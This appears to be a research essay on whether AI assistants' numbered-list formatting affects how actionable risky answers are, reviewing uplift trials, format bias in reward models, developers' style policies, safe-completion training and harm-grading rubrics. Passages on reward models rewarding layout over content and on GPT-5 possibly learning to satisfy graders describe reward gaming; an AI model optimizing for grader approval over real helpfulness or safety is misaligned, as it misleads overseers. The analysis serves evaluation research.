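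A user with access to AI gets facts that might take hours to find online, can ask follow-up questions, and receives replies within seconds or minutes, often in numbered steps. These trials measure only the combined effect of content, dialogue, speed and layout.

Layout could matter a lot even though the overall effect was small, because wrong facts could have cancelled out any help people got from clear steps. The large effect on computer tasks doesn't prove that layout matters, since new facts could account for all of it.

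To isolate the effect of layout, a trial would give everyone the same AI and randomly vary how it presented its answers. Education researchers already vary the kind of help in this way. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes a statistics course in which some students had no AI, some had unrestricted AI, and some had an AI that guided them. On a later quiz without help, the guided students scored about 16 points higher than the unrestricted ones, although chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.079). Because both of these groups had AI, comparing them tests the kind of help rather than access to AI, though the study did not examine lists.

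Adding such a comparison to a laboratory trial would be cheaper than running a new one. METR puts the cost of the eight-week trial at $1.9 million, with four people working on it for more than a year, and notes that most costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward. An AI told to answer in paragraphs could be added in the same way. The number of participants would be a bigger obstacle. Suppose that switching from steps to paragraphs lowered success at growing cells from 69% to 60%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that drop would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as either group had in 2025. Recruiting 880 people would be far easier for a trial of an everyday task, such as building bookcases.

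### Is the bottleneck skill or the AI?

One reading of the laboratory trial is that skill limits novices, and that better on-screen answers would change little. The small overall effect and the popularity of YouTube support this reading, as does the fact that 17 AI users had a workable plan for assembling DNA and still failed.

The other reading is that the trial understated what AI can do, because the models were weak by later standards and people didn't use them well. METR points out that a trial measures a model's ability combined with the user's ability to draw on it, and that many people may be slow to learn. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. As an example of poor use, METR notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. But people who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing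 cells, and METR says more data is needed to know whether images help.

The argument about older models is stronger. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the transcripts and cope much better with badly written questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that AI agents have beaten the typical expert at designing DNA on a computer. For evidence on what novices can do, however, the review still cites the two trials that used models from 2025. The evidence that newer models give better advice does not yet show that novices achieve more with them in the lab.

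The DNA task gives a rough idea of how much each reading explains. Of the 48 AI users who requested materials but didn't finish, 31 had a plan that couldn't work and 17 had one that could. Bad plans account for more of the failures than poor execution does, though some of the 31 would surely have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. Newer models should reduce the number of bad plans, but they may do less about poor execution unless they also get better at helping people notice and correct mistakes as they work.

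If manual skill is the main limit, turning an assistant's steps into paragraphs would barely affect who succeeds. If bad advice was the main limit, layout could matter more as the advice improves, because making it easier to find your place in a plan helps only if the plan is workable. In 2025, 29 of the 60 people who requested materials had a workable plan.

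## Why assistants answer in lists and headings

People in the laboratory trials could ask an AI for any layout they liked. If they didn't, they got steps or paragraphs depending on the model's defaults. Those defaults come partly from what developers want and partly from training that rewards the kind of answer people choose over others.

### How much formatting assistants use

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They replaced every word with "xxx", leaving only the bold, italics, headings, numbering, bullets and code blocks. A classifier trained on the results identified the right assistant 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

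Many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings, while the other four assistants used both more often. In numbered lists, ChatGPT tended to bold each key point and add a title, whereas Claude used plain numbers and bullets.

Most of this formatting seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Sun and colleagues also tested four smaller models in two versions, one trained as an assistant and one trained only to continue text. From the skeletons alone, the classifier picked the right model 77.7% of the time for the assistant versions and 38.5% for the text-only versions, compared with 25% for guessing. The text-only versions were probably harder to tell apart because they mostly wrote plain text. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they were continuing web pages while the assistants were answering questions.

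Exact rates are harder to find. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed collections of earlier models' answers and found bold text in fewer than 2% of answers. Lists were about 20 times as common, which would put them in up to 40% of answers.

For newer models, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, took 910 questions, removed any request for a particular format, and put them to ten models. They then recorded which of 66 formatting features each answer contained. Dividing their totals by 910 gives the average for each model:

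| Model | Formatting features per answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1 |

These counts show how many different features an answer uses, so one short list counts the same as 40 bullets. Some of the features, such as giving an overview before the details, go beyond visible formatting. Claude is again at the plain end, but only by a small margin. One of the two Qwen3.6 models used about 50% more features than the other, so the preferences of their shared developer can't fully explain how its models format answers.

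The habits are fairly easy to override. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B followed a single formatting instruction 86.8% of the time when it went against the model's unprompted behavior, and 91.3% of the time when it matched. They kept only the harder instructions for this test, so ordinary requests for plain paragraphs probably succeed more often.

### How a preference becomes a habit

The usual method for training an assistant on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two answers to the same question and picks one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to give any answer a single score, *r*. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

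A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. The further one answer's score rises above the other's, the closer the higher-scoring answer's chance gets to 100%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The data record which answer won but not why, so if answers with lists win slightly more often, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers with lists.

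Suppose two answers have the same content, and the one with numbered steps gets a formatting bonus of 0.4. Its predicted chance of winning is sigmoid(0.4), or about 60%. If the prose answer has slightly better content, worth 0.3, the numbered answer's chance falls to sigmoid(0.1), or about 52%, which still slightly favors it.

Training can make a 60% advantage much larger. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the assistant write five answers to each question, then trained it to favour the one with the highest reward score over the one with the lowest. If all five were equally good and each had an even chance of containing a list, the reward model's bonus for lists would mean that an answer with a list scored highest unless all five were prose. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real answers differ in quality, which weakens the effect, but the reward model applies its bonus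 every time, whereas human raters disagree with one another.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that an assistant can easily raise its score through formatting. Adding bullets to an answer takes much less effort than getting its facts right.

### Early evidence of format bias

A *format bias* is a preference for an answer because of its formatting rather than its content. Zhang and colleagues looked for one in people by examining almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two AI models. The winning answers contained more bold text and lists than the losing ones. They were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, so some answers with lists may have won because they were fuller.

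The evidence for format bias is clearer in AI raters than in people. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a list, removed only the list formatting, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. It chose the list about 76% of the time, and in a similar test of bold text it chose the bold version about 90% of the time. Across six openly available preference models, win rates for lists ranged from 50% to 93.5%. No people judged these pairs, so the evidence for a human format bias still comes from the Arena votes, where formatting and content varied together.

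A high win rate can come from a small bonus. A reward model that added just 0.01 to the score of every list would score the list higher in every matched pair. The percentages show how consistently each model favoured a format, so they can't be used in the formula to calculate how much better the prose would need to be to win.

Zhang and colleagues showed that it takes few examples to bias a reward model towards lists. They first trained a model on a large set of comparisons from which they had removed every answer containing a list. This model favoured lists in 51% of matched pairs, which is close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the winning answer had a list and the losing answer was the same text without it.

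| Share of biased pairs added | Matched pairs in which the list scored higher |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The original set had at most 71,600 comparisons, so the first big jump took no more than about 100 extra pairs. So few may have been enough because nothing else in the data contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, some answers with lists lose, which should keep the bonus for lists smaller. The experiment shows that a reward model can pick up a bias from very little data, but it doesn't show how biased the reward models behind commercial assistants are.

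The bias carried over into the assistants. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with four different reward models, and each one made it use more bold text and lists, even the one trained on data without lists. In another experiment, training in rounds, with the assistant writing new answers for scoring each time, increased the bias. One round with 20,000 questions produced about as much bias as a single pass through 60,000, and later rounds added more.

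Removing the data that contained lists or bold deleted 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model worse at recognising good answers. Its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Keeping the data and training the reward model to split its score into one part for quality and another for formatting worked better. This reduced the win rate for lists from 92.5% to 54% with no loss of accuracy on those questions.

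The question raters answer may also affect format bias. The bias was weaker in a dataset where GPT-4 had rated answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that appearance influences these specific ratings less than it influences a general judgment of which answer is better.

### When people chose the plainer answer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later tested five reward models on 1,000 Arena votes that went against the expected bias. In each vote, the losing answer was at least 30% longer than the winner and had at least as much formatting. On average, the models gave the higher score to the answer the person had chosen only 32.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

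The result shows that reward models often get it wrong when people prefer the plainer answer. It doesn't show how often people have that preference, because Liu and colleagues picked only votes in which style and preference conflicted. Length may explain more of these errors than layout, since the two answers in a pair could have the same amount of formatting.

Liu and colleagues' remedy adjusts a reward model after training. Such a model turns each answer into many numbers and calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. They estimated which combination of those numbers rises and falls with a feature such as length, confidence or formatting, then reduced the weight on that combination. This removed much of the bias towards long answers and raised the average match with people's choices to 50.8%, but on these votes the average reward model still had almost no ability to predict which answer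 people liked.

A second test used pairs in which the better answer was presented more plainly. Before the edit, the better answer scored higher in only 26% of general chat pairs and 41% of mathematics pairs, but in 85% of safety pairs. Perhaps answers to a safety question often differ in whether they help at all, and a difference that large outweighs any bonus for style. If so, format bias may have little effect on whether an assistant refuses a risky request, and more on how it lays out its answer when it does help.

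Liu and colleagues also trained two small assistants with an original reward model and with its edited version. With the original, the average answer from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 words to 331, but its quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 on a ten-point scale, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5. With the edited version, the average answer was 285 words and its quality was 4.53. Llama-3.2-3B also gave shorter answers with the edited version, but their quality was the same as with the original. So both assistants wrote longer answers with the original reward model than with the edited one, but the judge didn't rate them higher. Liu and colleagues didn't report how many lists or headings the assistants used, so the result is more about length than layout.

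### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes default instructions because many requests don't specify a style. Someone who asks for code, for example, might want a full explanation or just code that runs. In its summary of the style section, OpenAI mentions "neat bullet points" as one possible format and says the goal is clarity and usability.

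OpenAI makes as many of these defaults as it can into "guidelines", which a model may set aside when the context suggests that the user wants something else. According to the October 2025 version, customisation should never override principles above the guideline level, so a user's tastes can change the style of an answer more easily than they can change the safety rules.

A model may not do what its developer intends. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as partly a target. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering every part of the Spec that concerns text conversations. Another model judged that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and the more recent GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover style together with honesty, safety and other areas, so compliance on formatting alone could be higher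 or lower.

Anthropic has changed what it wants from Claude on lists, or at least how it describes this. Its apps add a hidden set of instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. In 2025, Anthropic's *System Prompts* told Claude not to use bullets or numbered lists in reports, documents and explanations unless the user asked for them. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, also allows lists when the content has enough parts that a list makes it clearer. Otherwise, Claude should use only the formatting needed for clarity.

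The 2026 instructions also rule out any formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because formatting can feel too formal. Claude should never use bullets when it declines a task, since the extra care of writing sentences "helps soften the blow". Both rules are about tone, and clarity is the only reason Anthropic gives that bears on whether people can use an answer.

For conversations that seem risky, the same instructions recommend saying less and keeping replies short, but they don't mention layout. One rule does mention steps, saying that if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should not give diet or exercise guidance with specific numbers, targets or step-by-step plans. The rule excludes specific numbers and targets as well as steps, so a paragraph containing calorie targets would also break it.

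Breunig (2026) compares the old and new instructions in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and blames the earlier rule for some of the bad writing in Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. He says these models "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. This is one user's impression, unsupported by measurements, but it is plausible. A ban on bullets removes the line breaks without supplying the connecting words that turn separate points into an argument, so the reader may get the disadvantages of both layouts.

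Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's style comes from such instructions and how much from training. The instructions Anthropic publishes are incomplete because, as the software developer Simon Willison has pointed out, the company adds more for particular features. They also apply only to Claude's apps. Anthropic says updates to them don't affect the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. Sun and colleagues collected their answers through APIs, so if the published instructions didn't affect the API then either, Claude's sparing use of bold and headings in 2024 came from its training.

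Anthropic has repeatedly told Claude to avoid excess formatting, including lists, which it would have little reason to do if Claude already used as little as it wanted. This also suggests that training sometimes encourages more formatting. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of the character it hopes to give the model, Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match its intentions. An assistant's default layout therefore reflects both what its developer asked for and what raters chose, in proportions that nobody outside the company can measure.

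### Choosing an answer and using it

The experiments on medicine labels and conditional rules found real advantages for some lists, and raters may choose lists partly because lists have helped them in the past. But the reward model would give lists higher scores whether or not raters were right that lists help, because the training data contain only their choices.

Arena voters don't have to try out an answer before they vote, and an AI rater such as GPT-4 can't physically try one out. If raters compared the complete prose for the bookcase with the bare steps just by reading them, some would surely choose the bare steps, which look organised and take a few seconds to read. They wouldn't notice the missing details unless they tried to build the bookcase. With enough votes like that, a reward model would learn to give high scores to tidy instructions that don't work.

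This could happen even with conscientious raters, since readers of medicine labels and users of emergency manuals also preferred layouts that did not measurably work best for them. A developer that wanted its reward model to track actionability could have some raters build the bookcase before voting. This would be slow and expensive, but the votes would then depend on whether the instructions worked.

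## How safety policies and graders define actionable content

A developer that wants an assistant to withhold dangerous help has to decide how much help is too much and check a huge number of answers against that standard. Other language models do most of the checking, following written instructions. If those instructions treated numbered steps as dangerous, training would discourage them on risky subjects even if the numbering made no difference to what anyone could do with the answer.

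### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle dual-use subjects. OpenAI's earlier models, including o3, learned to judge the user's request and then either comply in full or refuse. The paper illustrates the problem with two requests for the same hazardous technical information. o3 refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious and fully answered the other.

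Safe-completion shifts the judgement to the answer. The model should answer harmless questions fully. If the content is restricted but not banned, the model should give "high-level, non-operational" guidance. If it can't safely help even in part, it should politely decline, briefly say why, and offer alternatives.

The assistant first learns these responses from examples. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the safety policy for that kind of content, and the model works out which response the policy calls for before it answers. Another model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the examples and trains the assistant on what remains, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In a second stage, reward models score the assistant's own answers.

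OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy called for a refusal whenever a request sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new threshold is *meaningful facilitation*, meaning that an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Graders assess this on several dimensions, including procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data, and ideation (supplying ideas). Highly actionable or targeted support for wrongdoing counts as unsafe, but the model may give general information, such as a broad overview of well-known car theft methods. If a user clearly states a harmful intention, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

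None of the four named dimensions is about layout, though procedural guidance comes close. In the bookcase example, the complete prose contains procedural guidance (how far to drive the screws) and troubleshooting (how to correct a crooked frame). The bare numbered steps contain much less procedural guidance and no troubleshooting, so a grader who applied these dimensions carefully would rate the prose as more helpful. OpenAI similarly separates content from style in its announcement of the Model Spec, ruling out "detailed instructions" for a bomb in one passage and giving guidance on style in another.

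Yuan and colleagues don't print the full policies, however, and a grader could still take a numbered list as a sign of procedural guidance.

### What the reward favours

In the second stage of training, one reward model scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer that follows the policy completely gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

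Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation. A perfectly helpful but wholly unsafe answer earns 0, as does a perfectly safe but useless one, whereas averaging the scores would give each answer 0.5.

The scores below are invented, for six possible answers to one dual-use question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
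| Some restricted detail | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| One-line refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| General information, in paragraphs | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The same information, with headings and bullets | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same bulleted answer, if the safety grader penalises lists | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The answer with some restricted detail is more helpful than the general ones but gets a lower reward than either version with full marks for safety. Training would therefore push the model towards general information. It would also favour bullets over paragraphs if the helpfulness grader scored bullets higher for clarity and formatting did not affect the safety score.

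If a clearer layout raises helpfulness by Δh and leaves safety unchanged, the reward rises by s × Δh. The gain is largest for a completely safe answer and zero for a completely unsafe one. Dropping a list therefore raises the reward only if the safety grader penalises layout, and the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the lost helpfulness. With these numbers, the bulleted answer earns a higher reward than the paragraphs as long as its safety score is above 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.86.

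It is unknown how much OpenAI's helpfulness model rewards layout. In the evaluations after training, the top helpfulness mark was for "clear, detailed, on-point guidance", and a tidy layout could make an answer seem clearer. Other AI raters have rated a list above the same text without list formatting, but OpenAI's reward model may not do the same.

Yuan and colleagues' example of a safe GPT-5 answer declines the request in two sentences, then offers safer help in five bullets, split into two groups. It leaves out the figures the user wanted. Another published example, about shoplifting, is a plain paragraph. Two examples can't establish how the model usually formats such answers, but the first shows that OpenAI was willing to present a bulleted answer as an example of a safe one.

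### How well safe-completion worked

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt from each model. They compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in design, training data and general ability as well as in safety training. They also compared two smaller models that OpenAI built to differ only in their safety training.

From o3 to GPT-5, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion also improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety on the other prompts stayed about the same, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity.

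The controlled pair's helpfulness score on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that gain may come from how the scale works. A bare refusal scores 1, and a reply that adds safety education scores 2 even if it gives no direct help with the task. An assistant that still refused every malicious request could therefore gain a point by explaining the danger. The explanation may well make the reply better, but the higher score isn't evidence that the user could do more.

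Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones that only looked risky. Among answers graded unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's were in the two worst categories, moderate and high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave unsafe answers less often, so its overall rate of seriously harmful answers was lower relative to o3's than these percentages suggest.

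The controlled pair gives less reason to credit safe-completion with all of GPT-5's advantage over o3, some of which may come from GPT-5's greater ability or different training data. On the biology prompts, the two models in that pair were about equally safe, although the one trained with safe-completion was roughly half a point more helpful and its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written each answer.

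| Human rating | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers rated "unsafe", the worst category, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they were also much more likely to prefer the models trained with safe-completion.

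These ratings support OpenAI's claim that the new answers are more useful without being less safe. They are weak evidence about the effect of layout, because an answer that replaces a one-line refusal usually differs in content and length as well as formatting. Reviewers may have liked the alternatives an answer offered, its bullet points, or both.

A general answer isn't necessarily safe, either. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of prompts that keep the task the same but vary the apparent intent. It reports that models can give unsafe answers even in abstract form. Removing practical steps from an answer may therefore leave dangerous information in it, and turning those steps into a paragraph would remove even less. The paper also reports that minor paraphrases of a request can change how models respond. Good average scores can hide this inconsistency.

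### How rubrics mix steps with detail

Academic researchers often publish the exact instructions they give their graders, which makes it easier to see where layout might affect a score. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied why models lose some of their safety training when developers later train them on other material, in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They had GPT-4o grade answers to 520 harmful prompts on whether they refused and how specific and convincing any harmful content was.

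The specificity scale ran from 1 to 5, with 5 for "step-by-step operational detail a bad actor could directly use". "Step-by-step" could mean that an answer covers each action in order, which a paragraph can do, or that it is formatted as a list. The PEMAT's phrase "manageable, explicit steps" has the same ambiguity, but AHRQ's examples show that ordinary sentences can qualify. The specificity scale has no such examples.

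The difference could affect the overall score. In one analysis, Zhang and colleagues calculated harm as (1 − f)(s + c)/10, where *f* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *s* is specificity and *c* is how convincing the answer is. Suppose a grader gave the complete bookcase instructions 4 out of 5 for convincingness in both layouts, but gave the prose 4 for specificity and the numbered version 5. The harm scores would be 0.8 and 0.9, and the extra 0.1 would come entirely from the numbering, because the content is the same.

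The scale also defines only its two ends, leaving the grader to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as actionable if it did not refuse and reached a chosen level of specificity. They did this for an uncensored Llama 3 model and for three versions with different safety training:

| Version of the model | Specificity of 3 or more | Specificity of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
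| Uncensored | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| Trained on fixed refusals | 23.5% | 4.0% |
| Trained on another model's usual safe replies | 21.9% | 3.3% |
| Trained to explain why a request is harmful | 20.8% | 5.2% |

The version trained to explain the harm looks best at the lower threshold and second worst at the higher one. The differences are small. At the higher threshold, it gave about 27 actionable answers compared with 21 from the version trained on fixed refusals, and chance could easily explain the gap. Still, a developer choosing between these methods could reach opposite conclusions by moving the threshold one point.

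Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no ready-made scale for actionable content, because most of it consists of factors for the model to weigh in "holistic judgments". In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution into 329 separate criteria and built a reward whose priorities they could adjust. They then used a different model to judge the results on separate scales for harm and helpfulness.

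Graders using the harm scale consider whether an answer provides "specific, actionable, or operational detail" towards a harmful goal. The top helpfulness score goes to an answer specific and detailed enough for the user to "act on it directly". On a harmful request, the two scales therefore measure nearly the same property. When Gaebler and colleagues gave more weight to helpfulness in training, helpfulness and harm both rose. The overlap between the scales didn't guarantee this result, because the training reward used other criteria, such as engaging with the user's final goals. But any change that added usable detail would tend to raise both scores.

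Graders scoring harm are told to disregard how well an answer is written, and graders scoring helpfulness can give full marks to a terse but usable answer. This should limit the influence of layout, though a grader might still find the same detail more "actionable" in a list.

Both scales also ignore accuracy. The harm grader is told not to judge whether the answer is correct, and the helpfulness grader has to take it at face value. An unworkable plan like those some AI users followed in the eight-week laboratory trial could therefore score highly on both scales if it were specific and confident. Ignoring accuracy is a reasonable precaution when graders can't check hazardous claims, but it means the scores measure how actionable an answer appears.

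For some of their training data, Gaebler and colleagues had models rewrite harmful drafts to make them less harmful. They told the models to keep each draft's "overall shape" but replace specifics with general statements, substitute milder means, imply things instead of spelling them out, and describe a situation instead of giving directions. The last change could turn a procedure into a description, but the instructions didn't call for removing numbers or bullets, so a rewritten list could remain a list, like the bare bookcase steps.

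In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count an answer to a harmful request as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request, and useful, meaning that it gives sound and effective help towards the goal. This definition doesn't mention steps. Their instructions to graders add that content isn't useful if it adds nothing to the request. The earlier rubrics they reviewed were less consistent. One covered only whether content was unsafe, another required specific details, and a third had graders consider clarity along with detail and accuracy. Under the third, layout could affect the score by making an answer clearer.

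### Why the scores can't show that steps cause harm

Suppose researchers collected answers to risky questions and found that those with numbered steps had higher harm scores. If the rubric reserved its top score for step-by-step detail, the finding would partly reflect how the rubric defines harm. The numbered answers might also contain more detail, or the layout might make them easier to act on. The harm scores alone couldn't separate these explanations.

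An experiment that used the scores as its outcome would be circular in the same way. If a developer trained its assistant to avoid lists and the harm score fell, the assistant might have become less useful to bad actors, or it might only have stopped using lists, which the grader penalised.

Human ratings only partly avoid this problem. *SPEAK EASY* (Chan, Ri et al., 2025) found that people's ratings of how harmful an answer was depended more on its informativeness than on its actionability, which the study defined partly by clear steps. But these ratings were opinions about the text and didn't measure what readers could do with it.

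OpenAI's results have a milder version of the problem. Its training rewarded answers for following its safety policies, and its main evaluation checked answers against similar policies. GPT-5 might therefore have learned to satisfy the graders while improving less in safety than its scores imply. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by having reviewers assess answers, and a model grade the severity of harm, without seeing the policy. Because these checks agree, the gains are unlikely to come only from satisfying the graders, but the checks still judge only the text of the answers.

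Graders can also give high harm scores to answers that promise help but don't provide it. Yang and colleagues tested nearly 20 existing ways of scoring harm, including GPT-4o with several sets of instructions. Some of the test answers agreed to a harmful request, perhaps announcing a step-by-step guide, and then stopped. One set of instructions told GPT-4o to classify such answers as safe, but GPT-4o still gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. The answers contained no operational detail, so the score had little to do with it. The agreement to help may have mattered more than any mention of steps, but the test didn't separate the two.

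The best existing method was much simpler. It measured how many words from a known harmful answer to each prompt appeared in the answer being tested. It scored 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1 for ranking harmful answers above harmless ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.750 with the existing instructions that worked best for it. Rearranging a paragraph into a list would barely change the number of matching words. The method needs a known harmful answer for comparison and could miss a harmful answer that used different words, but its success suggests that a grader can ignore layout and still do well on this test.

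Yang and colleagues then used the word counts and some human labels to train a small grader on 300 examples. It scored 0.896, partly because it was much better at recognising empty promises. So graders can be trained to ignore some misleading signals, although nobody appears to have done this specifically for lists.

The wording of a grader's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one model gave noticeably different safety verdicts when researchers reworded its instructions without changing their meaning. One set of wordings, which included calling the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist", consistently made it classify more answers as harmful. The study had no human labels to show which verdicts were more accurate. If rewording the instructions can change the results, a small difference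 in harm scores between lists and paragraphs would be weak evidence even without the circularity.

Researchers could test the effect of layout directly and with little effort. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for length, giving a grader a short refusal and a padded one for each prompt. Both received the safest score, so extra words alone made no difference, at least for refusals with no harmful content. To test layout, researchers could ask graders to rate the actionability of the complete bookcase instructions as prose and as steps, then have people build the bookcase from each version. If the graders scored the steps higher but the builders did equally well with both, the difference in scores would measure the graders' format bias.

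## Should an assistant change its style when the subject is risky

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to choose a style for risky subjects without knowing how much the numbering matters. Their main options are to keep the usual layout and all the detail, keep the layout but cut detail, or cut both.

### Three policies for one question

Suppose someone asks how to store household cleaning products safely. Under the first policy, the assistant gives a full answer in steps:

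1. Leave each product in its original container, with the label on and the cap closed.
2. Use a cupboard with a lock or child-proof catch, above a small child's reach.
3. Keep bleach on a separate shelf from toilet cleaners, descalers and anything containing ammonia, because leaks that mix can give off poisonous gas.
4. Choose somewhere cool and dry, away from the boiler.

Under the second policy, the steps stay but lose their detail:

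1. Keep products in suitable containers.
2. Store them out of children's reach.
3. Keep incompatible products apart.
4. Choose a suitable place.

Under the third, the assistant cuts both:

> Store cleaning products securely, out of children's reach, and keep incompatible ones apart. The labels have more advice.

The second answer looks as organised as the first, but a parent who doesn't know which products are incompatible can't follow step 3, and that missing fact is the one most likely to prevent an accident. The first policy is clearly best for this question, since manufacturers print the same warning on the bottle. Developers already cut detail on more dangerous subjects. Safe-completion is closest to the second policy because it removes restricted detail but can leave the bullets.

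A fourth option is to give all the detail in a paragraph. This is the only policy that relies on layout alone to reduce risk. The second and third policies also differ mainly in layout, but under either one the answer contains little that anyone could act on.

### The case for plainer answers

The best argument for a plainer style is consistency. Lists helped people understand medicine labels, and clinicians found a dose about twice as fast in an emergency aid that grouped its information well. Anyone who cites these results to defend lists for honest readers should expect lists to help dishonest readers too.

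A developer could also make this change with one instruction and no retraining. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when researchers told twelve models to write in prose, eleven stopped using headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists completely, and the twelfth almost completely. Unlike a refusal, a full answer in paragraphs still gives honest users all the information.

Small frictions can have large effects when many people face them. Far more American workers save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to fill in a form. Small differences in error rates also add up over a long task. If one error ruins a 14-step job, as assumed earlier, raising the error rate per step from 4% to 5% would cut the chance of finishing from about 56% to 49%.

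Finally, a developer might argue for caution because nobody has measured how layout affects hazardous tasks, and the effect could be larger than the everyday experiments suggest. If the possible harm is severe and irreversible, even an uncertain benefit may justify making some answers harder to read.

### The case against

Most of the risk seems to come from content. In the eight-week laboratory trial, many AI users failed to assemble DNA because their plan couldn't work, and no layout would have fixed that. Replacing a list with a paragraph adds little protection, whether the assistant has removed the dangerous detail or left it in.

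Using a plainer style for risky subjects would mostly hurt honest users, and there are many of them. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice. Only some of these concern risky subjects, but those subjects include medicines, electrical repairs and what to do after an accident. A plainer style would be hardest for people with limited working memory, for whom W3C recommends separate steps.

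Avoiding lists on risky subjects could do the most harm in emergencies. Someone with a burn may need to cool it under running water for 20 minutes, take off any rings before the skin swells, and then cover it loosely with cling film. With one hand under the tap, they could find the next step more easily in a list. This argument relies on the theory that lists help readers keep their place, because the simulator trials of emergency aids didn't include a version written in paragraphs.

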